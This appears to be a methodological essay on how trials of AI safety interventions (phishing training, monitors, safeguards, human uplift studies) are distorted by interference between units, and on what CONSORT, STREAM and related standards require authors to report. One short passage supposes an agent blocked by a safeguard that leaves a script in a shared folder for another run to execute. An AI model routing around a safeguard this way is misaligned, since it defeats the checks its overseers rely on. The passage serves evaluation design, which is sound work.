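# Reporting standards for evaluations of AI safety interventions with interference between units

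## Interference and why it distorts a trial report

Interference occurs when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. A unit is whatever the experimenter assigns to a condition or measures, such as a person, a team, a user account or a single attempt by an AI agent at a task (a run). For example, vaccinating one child may protect an unvaccinated classmate from infection. In AI safety, an employee who has taken a course on AI-written scams may warn an untrained colleague about a scam, which the colleague then avoids.

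An ordinary trial report gives the difference in outcomes between a treated group and an untreated one. When units interfere, the untreated group no longer shows what would have happened without the treatment. A reader cannot work out from this difference alone what the treatment would do if an organisation adopted it everywhere.

An "AI safety intervention" here means a measure that aims to reduce harm from AI systems or their misuse, and that a trial can assign to some units but not others. The term covers staff training, warnings to users, monitoring of users or agents, limits on who may use a model, and safeguards in the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Large field trials of staff training mostly concern phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password), so phishing trials appear often below.

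### One unit, two potential outcomes

In a randomised trial, each unit $i$ has two potential outcomes, $y_i(1)$ under treatment and $y_i(0)$ under control. The effect on that unit is $y_i(1) - y_i(0)$, which can't be measured directly because nobody observes both outcomes. But assigning units at random makes the two arms alike on average apart from the treatment, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect.

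All this assumes that a unit has only two potential outcomes. Cox stated the assumption in 1958, and Rubin gave it its usual form in 1980 as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. (SUTVA also requires that the treatment come in a single version.) Without the two-outcome assumption, unit $i$'s outcome depends on every unit's assignment and is written $y_i(z_i; \mathbf{z}_{-i})$, where $z_i$ is the unit's own assignment and $\mathbf{z}_{-i}$ is everyone else's (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017, *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*). In a trial of twenty units, each unit then has up to $2^{20}$ potential outcomes, a little over a million. The effect of treating unit $i$ may differ with each arrangement of the other nineteen assignments, so neither that effect nor the average effect has a single value.

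A toy model shows what happens to the reported number. Suppose that

$$y_i = a + b z_i + c p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of other units that receive treatment. Here $b$ is what a unit's own treatment does and $c$ is what everyone else's treatment does to it. In a large trial both arms face practically the same $p_i$, so the difference between them is $b$. The change from treating nobody to treating everybody (the global effect) is $b + c$. The table gives two invented cases in which the outcome is the percentage of accounts that attackers compromise and half the units receive treatment.

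| | Nobody treated | Untreated half | Treated half | Everybody treated | Trial's difference | Global effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff warn colleagues ($b=-6$, $c=-8$) | 20 | 16 | 10 | 6 | −6 | −14 |
| Attackers move to unprotected accounts ($b=-20$, $c=+20$) | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The first trial understates the benefit of full adoption by more than half. In the second, a measure that only moves attacks between units appears to have a large benefit. A trial understates the global effect when treating other units changes a unit's outcome in the same direction as treating that unit, and overstates it when the directions are opposite.

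Even the estimate of the direct effect $b$ can be slightly wrong. In simulations with 100 randomly linked units, *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (2018) found that the difference in averages was below the direct effect when interference was positive and above it when interference was negative. This happens because, when the number of treatments is fixed, a treated unit uses up one of them, so it has on average slightly fewer treated neighbours than a control unit has.

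Trials with some interference can still be useful. Sävje and colleagues prove that, when interference is limited and the sample is large, the usual estimators come close to the average effect of changing one unit's treatment while the others receive theirs as the experiment assigned them. Conventional confidence intervals may still be wrong, and this average effect describes the trial as run, so it is a poor guide to full adoption when $c$ is large.

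### Spillover, contamination and correlated outcomes

Reports tend to conflate three different problems, and the literature adds to the confusion. *Preventing Treatment Spillover Contamination in Criminological Field Experiments* (Ariel, Sutherland and Sherman, 2018) joins two of the terms, "spillover" and "contamination", in its title. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates those two but classifies both as interference.

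Spillover is the change in a unit's outcome caused by other units' treatment. For example, if training makes employees report more suspicious emails, and the security team then removes those emails from every inbox, untrained employees benefit too. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company, which found that employees' reports allowed fast detection of new phishing campaigns. In the 12-month exercise reported in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the researchers chose a procedure to minimise the risk of employees warning one another about the tests. This protects the comparison, although in a real attack those warnings would be part of the defence.

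Contamination is a different problem, in which a control unit obtains the treatment itself. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomised 153 novices to do laboratory work either with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and the internet, or with the internet alone. They blocked LLMs for the control group on the devices and on the network, but in an exit survey 4 of the 76 control participants reported occasional use of AI tools. Only 5 control participants completed the main sequence of tasks, against 4 of 77 with LLM access, so four contaminated participants could in principle have affected the result. Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis without those four and reached the same conclusions, though they could exclude only participants who admitted using AI tools.

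A control participant who opens a chatbot on a private phone contaminates the control arm, which narrows the contrast between the arms and usually makes the treatment look weaker. This contamination does not violate the no-interference assumption, because no one else's assignment has changed that participant's outcome. Contamination and interference can occur together, as when a treated participant lends a control participant a login.

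Outcomes may also be alike within a group, or within one person's repeated results, when units do not influence each other. Members of a team under one strict manager may all handle AI tools carefully, regardless of who received the training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with repeated measurements, from 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked on one phishing email clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not clicked. Treating this whole gap of almost 11 points as the effect of the first click and the training page that followed it would overstate that effect, which the paper puts between about 1.4 and 7.1 points after adjusting for stable differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour. The paper concludes that most repeat clicking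 reflects who the employees are, which fits the lower bound better, since 7.1 points would be about two-thirds of the raw gap.

Correlation of this kind reduces the amount of information in the data, because ten results from one person are less informative than ten results from ten people. It does not change the meaning of the treatment effect. Analysts can account for it with suitable models, but correcting for correlation will not turn the −6 in the table into −14.

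### Routes by which one unit's treatment reaches another

Staff share training and warnings in conversation, and anything that protects the control group makes the treatment look less effective than it is. But if trained staff pass on a crude, misleading rule ("real colleagues never send links") and it leaves untrained staff more exposed, the trial overstates the training's effect.

The nearest studied case of interference through shared equipment is the police body camera. Ariel and colleagues discuss a prominent camera trial in which the treatment conditions were not independent across the units of analysis, and they argue against designs that guarantee large spillover, even when the alternative means a smaller sample. For example, an officer without a camera may be filmed by a colleague's camera at the same incident. Monitoring software on a shared workstation would likewise affect control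 users. If they know about the software and behave more carefully, the trial will underestimate the effect of monitoring.

Units can interfere with each other when they compete for a limited resource. The best measurements of this come from online marketplaces, where sellers compete for the same buyers. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) reports that Blake and Coey studied an email marketing experiment on eBay and concluded that estimates that ignored interference were about twice the true effect. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes experiments on Airbnb in which some listings had higher guest fees than others, and concludes that interference can account for at least 32.60% of an estimated effect.

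In an AI company, the scarce resource might be human reviewers. Suppose a new monitor flags many conversations from treated accounts, leaving reviewers less time for control accounts. Harm in the control arm rises, and the monitor looks more effective than it is. The bias reverses if the monitor saves reviewers time, because control accounts then get more attention.

**Displacement of attackers.** An attacker who meets a protected target may choose an unprotected one, which raises harm among controls and makes the protection look more effective than it is. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, a guide for crime analysts, gives an example from Britain, which required steering locks on new cars from 1970. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars. A trial comparing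 new cars with old ones would have counted this shift twice, as a fall in thefts of new cars and a rise in thefts of old ones.

That case is unusual, and the presence of attackers does not imply displacement. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review for security practitioners, found indications of displacement in 55% of the studies that measured it, but benefits spreading to unprotected places or targets in 90.9% of the studies that looked for that. When benefits spread, the treatment looks weaker than it is. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also considers displacement much less of a problem than people once believed, but cautions that research may undercount it when offenders move to places or crimes without good data.

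The results of a single experiment can also be hard to interpret. Blattman and colleagues tested extra policing in Bogotá in a study of 136,984 street segments, 1,919 of which were crime hot spots. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) reports that they estimated about 872 crimes moved to nearby streets. According to *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), the displacement was marginally significant for property crime and not significant for violent crime, and the t-tests behind those results may not measure interference well.

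We can only infer how far this carries over to AI. In computer security, *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* (2008) found that enforcement in the United States substantially increased attacks from other countries. This shows a change in where attacks come from, but not that attackers seek out weaker targets. *Step 49* offers a more useful hint, that offenders switch most easily between very similar targets. Two accounts on the same AI service, one with a new safeguard and one without, are nearly identical targets, and a user refused on the first can try the second within minutes.

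Two agent runs may share files, a cache or long-term memory, and what passes between them determines whether a safeguard looks weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose the safeguard blocks a forbidden command in a treated run and writes a notice to a shared log. If a control run reads the log and avoids the command, the safeguard looks weaker. If the blocked agent instead leaves a script in a shared folder and a control run executes it, the control arm looks worse and the safeguard looks stronger. This reasoning is by analogy with people, so an evaluator has to establish from the logs which of these happened.

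### Why the methods come from human uplift trials

A human uplift trial randomises people to AI access or no access and compares their performance on a task. The treatment is the AI system, not a safeguard, but these trials supply much of the available evidence on method. AI developers and governments use them to judge how dangerous a model is, so researchers have had practical reasons to learn how to keep a control group from using AI when it is available almost everywhere. The RAND-led interviews of Paskov and colleagues covered 16 such studies, 15 of them randomised. One interviewee contrasted them with a drug trial, in which a control patient probably cannot get the drug. Reporting guidance has concentrated on other kinds of evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for benchmarks and treats uplift studies as a distinct type of evaluation.

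The same practical problems arise in trials of safeguards, but the errors have different consequences. If the control group in an uplift trial gets help from the AI, the trial underestimates how much the AI adds, and a decision-maker may think the model safer than it is. In a trial of staff training, a useful measure looks less effective than it is if the training reaches the control group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with LLM access were 4.16 times as accurate as controls on biology questions. They logged all use of their own platform but could not rule out that participants used LLMs elsewhere. If some controls did, and it helped them, the true ratio is higher.

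### When nobody can withhold the treatment

Some treatments reach nearby units whatever the experimenter does. A warning in a company-wide channel reaches everyone who reads the channel, and a filter on the office network covers every computer behind it. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so Hong and colleagues had to block those answers for the control group, and Zhang and colleagues told controls to use a search setting that leaves them out. Rules can also make it hard to keep a control group untreated. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees in the control group who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw an error page instead of training material, but the control group, like all other employees, still had to complete security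 training once a year.

The average failure rate fell by only 2% with the extra training. That figure measures what the training added for people who had already taken the yearly course, not its effect on staff with no training at all. If trained employees warned their colleagues, the figure also understates the benefit of training everybody, but readers cannot tell from the figure alone whether this happened.

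A report on a trial like this therefore has to describe the control group's exposure to the treatment as carefully as the treatment itself. It should state which parts of the treatment controls received, whether directly or through other people or shared systems, how many controls received them, and when. It should also explain how the researchers found this out, because a network log and an exit survey will miss different things. Any physical separation should be described just as carefully. Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms, which hinders advice from passing between arms but still lets people in the same room learn from one another.

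## What existing reporting standards require

A reporting guideline lists what authors should include when they write up a study. The best-known guideline for randomised trials is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996 and revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Following it lets readers see what the researchers did and judge the result for themselves, but it does not make a trial valid.

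The same holds for newer AI standards. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for model reports, which developers publish alongside new AI models. A reviewer scores a report on 28 criteria, giving one point for each it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. A report can score well even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws.

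A reporting standard helps with interference only if at least one of its items would reveal it. For example, suppose that trained staff in a trial warn their untrained colleagues. The trial's report can follow a guideline fully and give the correct number of people in each arm and the correct difference between the arms, but readers may still not learn about the warnings.

### CONSORT items that bear on interference

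The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has a 30-item checklist, which its developers describe as a minimum, and a diagram that shows how many participants remained at each stage of a trial. The developers surveyed 317 people about possible changes in three rounds, then discussed the changes at a two-day meeting of 30 experts. In *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist*, Hopewell, Chan and Collins (2025) break each item into more specific requirements, several of which are useful when units interfere.

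Item 9 requires authors to state the unit of randomisation. If the trial randomised individual employees who share an office, a reader has reason to suspect interference. If authors designed the trial around estimands (exact definitions of the effect to estimate), item 7 requires them to state the objectives in those terms. Item 21b covers who was included in each analysis and in which group.

Other items cover what participants received. Authors describe which additional treatments, such as a second drug in a medical trial, were allowed or prohibited (item 13). They also give the number and percentage of participants in each group who received any that could have affected the outcome (item 24b). In a human uplift trial, authors could use item 24b to report control participants who used a forbidden chatbot, such as those Hong and colleagues found through an exit survey.

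Where appropriate, the flow diagram (item 22) includes the number of participants each care provider or centre treated. A trial of staff training could similarly give the number of employees per trainer or per office, which would show how closely treated people were grouped. Authors must also give exact reasons for excluding participants from the main analysis, and "protocol deviation" is not exact enough.

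All these items describe a participant's own treatment. A report that follows item 24b would show if a control employee took the course, but not if they sat beside a colleague who had taken it. No item on the design, conduct or participant flow of a trial mentions interference or spillover.

A report on the invented training trial from the previous section could therefore comply with every item above and give the difference of −6 percentage points without showing that training everybody would have lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

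### Extensions for trials that randomise groups

Researchers who expect people to influence each other often assign whole groups, called clusters, to one condition. Clusters can be offices or schools, for example. CONSORT has had an extension for cluster trials since 2004, updated in 2012 to match the 2010 checklist. Authors must define the cluster, explain why they used a cluster design, and say whether the intervention and the outcomes apply to the cluster, its members or both. They must also report the flow of both clusters and individuals, because losing one office of 200 people is different from losing 200 people across fifty offices.

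Of the reporting items, the reason for clustering comes closest to addressing interference. If researchers report that they clustered because they expected staff to share the training, readers learn which route of interference they had in mind. But researchers who clustered only because the software installs on a whole office at once can satisfy the item by citing "administrative convenience", which gives readers no information about interference.

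Knowing that the trial randomised offices does change how a reader should take the result. Suppose again that a person's own training lowers the compromise rate by 6 points and that training everyone else lowers it by a further 8. If researchers train everybody in half of the offices, and staff influence only people in their own office, the difference between the arms is the full −14. Now suppose that a quarter of the influence comes from people in other offices, half of whom have had the training. Starting from a rate of 20%, the rates become

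$$\text{trained offices: } 20 - 6 - 8\left(0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5\right) = 7$$

$$\text{untrained offices: } 20 - 8\left(0.25 \times 0.5\right) = 19$$

and the trial's difference is −12. Both trials could satisfy the 2012 version in full. To tell them apart, readers need to know how well the offices were isolated from each other, and the checklist has no item for that.

The extension also requires authors to report the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. They give the value they assumed when planning the sample size and the value they found for each primary outcome. The correlation affects precision, but it can't be used to detect interference, because it could be the same whether employees warn one another or answer to the same strict manager.

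Two later extensions cover designs in which clusters change condition during the trial. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the treatment and switches to it at a randomly chosen step, until all of them have it. The 2018 extension requires authors to describe the steps and periods, with a diagram, and to explain how the analysis handled changes over time. Interference can cause some of those changes. If offices that have already switched warn the ones still waiting, the waiting offices improve too. An analysis that adjusts for a general trend will count this improvement as part of the trend and underestimate the training's effect.

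In a cluster crossover trial, each cluster experiences both conditions in different periods, in random order. The 2025 CONSORT extension for this design covers carryover, which occurs when the treatment in one period still affects outcomes in the next. For example, staff who took a course in spring will remember some of it in autumn, when their office is supposed to serve as a control. If the unit is an office in a given period, carryover is a form of interference, because treating the office in spring changes the outcome of a different unit, the same office in autumn. No other CONSORT item comes closer to addressing interference, and this one covers only influence within a cluster over time.

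None of the three extensions has an item on influence between clusters or on the size of any spillover. All three extend CONSORT 2010, so their item numbers do not match those of the 2025 checklist. Anyone reporting a cluster trial will need to use both the 2025 checklist and the relevant extension for now.

### Standards written for AI

CONSORT also has a 2020 extension for trials of AI systems in medicine, CONSORT-AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), it adds 14 items, on matters such as the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with the system. The paper objects that CONSORT-AI assumes a medical setting and an intervention that stays the same throughout the trial, whereas a developer may update an AI service at any time. It also finds that existing frameworks neglect spillover and interference, but its example,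 unsanctioned use of a model, is really contamination.

STREAM's criteria are for benchmarks (tests of a model on a fixed set of questions), so it covers human uplift trials only in an appendix of provisional advice, which McCaslin and colleagues compiled from interviews with people who had run such trials. The appendix refers readers to CONSORT and similar documents for general guidance, and lists problems specific to uplift trials in chemistry and biology. Two of these problems are clear cases of interference.

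Interference can arise when participants share information. Those who know each other or work in the same place may talk about the task, and a control participant can then benefit indirectly from the AI. Recruiting everyone from one organisation makes this more likely, but some interviewees pointed out that organisations may have to use their own employees, or only people with a security clearance. Secrecy can therefore make interference worse, as well as affecting the published report.

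Shared laboratory equipment can also cause interference between participants. One participant may contaminate a laboratory hood (an enclosed workspace with controlled airflow) and spoil the samples of whoever uses it next. If both arms use the same hood, and AI access changes how often people make such mistakes, then control participants' results depend partly on the treatment of others. If each arm has its own hood, a treated participant's mistake cannot spoil a control sample, but a single accident may lower the results of a whole arm, and readers could mistake that for an effect of the AI. A report would need to list the shared equipment and which arms used it. The appendix does not recommend this much detail, only that evaluators report what they did to prevent rule-breaking and contamination, document notable cases, and discuss how these may have affected the results.

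*Principles and Guidelines* is the most ambitious attempt so far to set rules for such trials. -- 

### What practitioners do about interference

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people with experience of human uplift trials and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. They use "spillover" for the control group's indirect exposure to AI, through conversation, shared strategies or collaboration, and "contamination" for direct exposure, when a control participant opens a forbidden tool. McCaslin and colleagues also use "contamination" when a dirty laboratory hood spoils someone's results, so the phrase "we monitored contamination" is ambiguous on its own.

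Both problems get worse as a trial becomes more realistic. People who work side by side for weeks have time to swap advice and find ways around a block. A short trial in a controlled room reduces both problems but is less like ordinary AI use.

As remedies, the interviewees suggested giving control participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and monitoring what controls do. They also suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Some interviewees would then remove the rule-breakers from the data, which conflicts with intention-to-treat analysis. A bonus for good results makes participants try harder but also gives controls a reason to cheat.

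Most of these measures guard against contamination, but a restricted laptop does not stop a control participant from hearing a useful tip over lunch. The best remedy for spillover is to keep the two groups apart, by scheduling them at different times or recruiting people from scattered places. A report that lists only technical blocks therefore gives little information about spillover.

Published reports often give less than that. One interviewee complained that model reports make it very hard to know what the researchers did, even whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Three of the 16 trials covered in the interviews were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

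### Disclosure under security limits

Some of these omissions are justified, since a full account of a trial on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no points for the omission. Paskov and colleagues describe a similar approach, tiered access, in which the amount of detail depends on who is reading. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure.

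These arrangements depend on checks by outsiders, which seem to be rare. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as about 28%.

Security is a weak reason for leaving out details about interference in particular. Reporting the number of people per room, or that both arms used the same hood, does not carry the danger of publishing a pathogen's recipe. Trials of safeguards are harder, because describing how a blocked user got help may show attackers a way around the safeguard. Researchers could still report publicly that interference occurred and roughly how many units it affected, and the third party could confirm that it had examined how the user got help.

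The table compares the standards on the items that matter most here. "Text only" means the 2026 paper discusses the item outside its 33 guidelines.

| Reporting item | CONSORT 2025 | CONSORT cluster extensions | STREAM uplift appendix | 2026 guidelines for AI trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of randomisation | Yes | Yes | No | Text only |
| Reason for clustering | No | Yes | No | No |
| Flow of participants | Yes | Yes, with clusters | No | Yes |
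| Intracluster correlation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carryover between periods | No | Crossover extension only | No | No |
| Who is analysed, and in which group | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with intention-to-treat as primary |
| Controls who obtained the treatment | Yes, as additional treatment | No extra item | Notable cases | Yes |
| Spillover from treated units to controls | No | No | Notable cases | Text only |
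| Size of the spillover | No | No | No | No |

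## Naming the effect that is reported

Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin point out in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) that no single quantity replaces the ordinary average effect when units interfere. The candidates can differ in size and even in sign, so evaluators have to state which one is their estimand.

### Two companies with the same trial result

Suppose a company has a tool that warns staff when an AI system's output looks harmful, such as an instruction that would delete customer records. The company gives the tool to a random half of each team and measures the percentage of staff who act on a harmful output. Let $z$ be 1 for a person who has the tool and 0 for a person who does not, and let $s$ be the team's saturation, the share of its members who have the tool.

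In world A, people with the tool tell their colleagues what it has flagged, so everyone in the team benefits:

$$\text{rate} = 20 - 6z - 8s$$

In world B, people with the tool pass the flagged work to someone else, and it goes round the team until somebody acts on it:

$$\text{rate} = 20 - 6z + 6s$$

World A uses the numbers from the earlier example of trained staff who warn colleagues, so at 50% saturation the rate is 10% among staff with the tool and 16% among staff without it. In world B the two rates are 17% and 23%. The difference is −6 percentage points in both trials, but the global effect is −14 points in world A and 0 in world B.

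The rates themselves differ (16% against 23% among the untreated), but they help only a reader who knows that the rate would be 20% if nobody had the tool. A trial with no tool-free teams can't estimate that figure.

### The effects that Hudgens and Halloran defined

The usual vocabulary comes from Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, who had infectious diseases in mind. They considered people in groups, where a person's outcome may depend on how many others in the group receive the treatment. Write $\bar{Y}(z; s)$ for the average outcome of people with own treatment $z$ in teams with saturation $s$, and $\bar{Y}(s)$ for the average over everyone in those teams, treated or not. The effects are then:

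$$\text{direct effect at } s: \quad \bar{Y}(1; s) - \bar{Y}(0; s)$$

$$\text{indirect (spillover) effect of } s \text{ against } s': \quad \bar{Y}(0; s) - \bar{Y}(0; s')$$

$$\text{total effect of } s \text{ against } s': \quad \bar{Y}(1; s) - \bar{Y}(0; s')$$

$$\text{overall effect of } s \text{ against } s': \quad \bar{Y}(s) - \bar{Y}(s')$$

The global effect is the overall effect of 100% saturation compared with 0%, or $\bar{Y}(1) - \bar{Y}(0)$. The table gives all five effects for the warning tool, using 0% saturation as the comparison wherever the formula needs one.

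| Effect | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, at 50% | 10 − 16 = −6 | 17 − 23 = −6 |
| Spillover on the untreated, 50% against 0% | 16 − 20 = −4 | 23 − 20 = +3 |
| Total, 50% against 0% | 10 − 20 = −10 | 17 − 20 = −3 |
| Overall, 50% against 0% | 13 − 20 = −7 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Global, 100% against 0% | 6 − 20 = −14 | 20 − 20 = 0 |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the spillover effect, which in world A is −6 − 4 = −10. The overall effect averages the effect on people who have the tool (−10) and the effect on those who only have colleagues with it (−4). *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) explains that the weights are the shares of treated and untreated people, here half and half, which gives −7. The paper also notes that, awkwardly, the overall effect has a value only for a given way of assigning the treatment. At 25% saturation, it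 would be −3.5 in world A.

The direct effect should also be reported with a saturation. It is −6 at every saturation in both worlds above, but it would vary if the tool did less for people whose colleagues already warn them. Adding a term $+4zs$ to world A, for example, makes the rate $20 - 6z - 8s + 4zs$. The direct effect is then −6 in a team where nobody else has the tool, −4 at 50% saturation and −2 when nearly everyone has it. Karwa and colleagues show that any outcome can be split into a part for the person's own treatment, a part for everyone else's, and an interaction between the two, like the $4zs$ here. A reader can't assume that the interaction is zero, so "the direct effect was −4" is incomplete without "in teams where half of the staff had the tool".

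The earlier point that a treated unit has slightly fewer treated neighbours matters most in small teams. In a team of ten in which exactly five people have the tool, a person with it has four treated colleagues out of nine, and a person without it has five out of nine. If what matters in world A is the share of treated colleagues, and not the share of the whole team, the difference between the two kinds of people is

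$$-6 - 8\left(\tfrac{4}{9} - \tfrac{5}{9}\right) \approx -5.1$$

Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, regard Hudgens and Halloran's definition of the direct effect as flawed because it mixes the effect of a person's own treatment with a change in the treatment of the people around them. When the number of treated people is fixed, the definition can give a nonzero direct effect even if no one's own treatment affects them. Hu and colleagues prefer what Sävje and colleagues call the expected average treatment effect, in which one person's treatment changes while everyone else's stays as the trial assigned it. The two definitions agree when each person's treatment is assigned independently, as by separate coin tosses.

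### The same names for different quantities

The term "total effect" is not enough on its own in a report, because the names of these effects are not settled. Karwa and colleagues use "total treatment effect" for the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. In world A that is −14, while Hudgens and Halloran's total effect at 50% is −10. Hu and colleagues define an "average indirect effect" as the summed effect of one person's treatment on everyone else, which is −8 in world A, compared with −4 for the spillover effect in the table.

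*Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* lists further names, such as "individual" for the direct effect and "composite" for the total effect. It also warns that the terminology clashes with that of mediation analysis, which tests whether a treatment works through an intermediate variable. In mediation analysis, an "indirect effect" of the warning tool might be the part of its effect that comes from making its user more suspicious in general, with no second person involved.

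Even the sign of an effect can vary with the convention used. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* subtracts the outcome of vaccinated people from the outcome of unvaccinated people, so a vaccine that prevents disease has a positive effect. Under that convention, the direct effect of the warning tool is +6. Reports should therefore include the formula, or a description in words of what is subtracted from what, every time they use one of these names.

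### Which decision each effect informs

A company deciding whether to give everyone the tool needs the global effect, which is hard to estimate from an ordinary trial. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person gets the tool, and each person has ten close colleagues. The chance that a given person and all ten colleagues get it is one in 2,048, so very few people in the trial experience the conditions of full deployment. Karwa and colleagues prove that when a trial assigns treatment without regard to who influences whom, the sample size needed to estimate such an effect can, without further assumptions, grow exponentially with the number of people who influence each person.

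If the company can afford licences for only half of its staff, it needs the overall effect at 50%, which is −7 in world A and 0 in world B. The total effect would be a poor substitute because it leaves out the people without a licence. In world B the total effect is −3, but the rate in the untreated half is 3 points higher, which cancels the benefit.

A company with a partial rollout may want to know whether to extend it a little. Hu and colleagues prove that, in a trial with independent assignment, the direct and indirect effects as they define them add up to the rate at which the average outcome changes as everyone's chance of treatment rises slightly. In world A the sum is −6 − 8 = −14, so moving from 50% to 60% saturation would lower the rate of harmful actions by about 1.4 points. In world B the sum is 0. The calculation does not require teams at several saturations, but if the tool's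 benefit depends on how many colleagues have it, the result holds only near the trial's saturation.

The direct effect at the team's current saturation is the right one for advising a single user, who can install the tool but cannot control what colleagues do. In both worlds the advice would be to install it, since it lowers the user's own rate by 6 points. In world B, installing it helps the user but not the company, because the harm the user avoids falls on colleagues.

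The spillover effect matters to people who will not get the tool, such as contractors without a licence, and to anyone responsible for treating them fairly. People who will get the tool might want to know the total effect, which compares their position with what it would have been if the company had never introduced it.

### Partial interference

All of these definitions describe a team by its own saturation and ignore the rest of the company. That is harmless only if people influence nobody outside their own team. This assumption is called partial interference, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes as interference that can occur within groups but not between them. The groups might be villages that are far apart in a vaccine trial or, for the warning tool, teams that work on different projects in different buildings.

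If the teams share a chat channel, the assumption that influence stops at the edge of a team fails, and a team with 0% saturation no longer shows what would happen in the company without the tool. In the earlier example of the leaky offices, influence between offices led to a difference of −12 between trained and untrained offices, although the global effect was −14. Authors should explain why they believe the assumption holds and report what they know about contact between teams.

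*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), a survey of the field, reports that Hudgens and Halloran also stress a second assumption, that only the share of treated people in the group matters, not which people they are. Suppose that everyone in a team copies its senior engineer. Then a team in which the engineer has the tool does better than one in which only junior staff have it, even if saturation is 50% in both. The average outcome at 50% is still meaningful as an average over all the ways of picking half of the team, but it describes a rollout to a random half. A company that plans to start with its senior engineers, as many would, should not expect the same result.

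### Exposure mappings

Many populations do not divide into separate teams. For example, an employee may work with one group on Monday and another on Tuesday. Researchers then need a more general way to describe how much treatment reaches a person.

In *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, Manski (2013) treated a person's outcome as a function of everybody's treatments and considered assumptions under which that outcome stays the same across many different assignments. Useful assumptions lie between the ordinary no-interference case, where only the person's own treatment matters, and the case where any change in anyone's treatment may matter.

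Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, gave such assumptions the form that most researchers now use. An exposure mapping is a rule that takes the whole assignment, together with facts about a person such as a list of their contacts, and returns that person's exposure level. A simple mapping for the warning tool has four levels:

- no tool, and no contact with the tool
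- no tool, but at least one contact with the tool
- the tool, but no contact with the tool
- the tool, and at least one contact with the tool

In a trial of twenty people, this reduces each person's potential outcomes from about a million to four. Researchers can then compare average outcomes between any two levels. For instance, the difference between the second level and the first is the effect on an untreated person of having at least one treated contact. Aronow and Samii applied their method to a field experiment with an anti-conflict programme for middle school students, to learn how the programme's effects spread from participants to their friends.

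The mapping is correct, in Aronow and Samii's sense, if any two assignments that give a person the same exposure level also give that person the same outcome. With the four levels above, this means that five treated contacts have the same effect as one, and that a treated friend of a friend has no effect. Both claims are doubtful for warnings, because people pass warnings on.

### Is an exposure mapping just a guess?

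A sceptic could object that an exposure mapping replaces one unclear number with another, since the authors chose the exposure levels and could have chosen others. Aronow and Samii concede much of this, saying that the analyst has to use substantive judgement about how far interference extends.

The trial's own data also cannot establish that an exposure mapping is correct. Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* that, for any test meant to detect a wrong mapping, the worst-case rates of rejecting a correct mapping and accepting a wrong one add up to at least one. By that measure, no test does better than ignoring the data and deciding at random. The result holds for every exposure mapping and every sample size. Passing a test therefore does not show that a mapping is correct, although some tests do detect some kinds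 of error, and a researcher who can rule out other kinds in advance may learn from them.

People also often respond to what their colleagues do, and not only to whether those colleagues have the tool. One person's treatment can then affect a second person's behaviour, which affects a third's, and so on through the company. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (2024) points out that the only correct mapping in this case is the full list of everyone's assignments, so no simple mapping can be correct.

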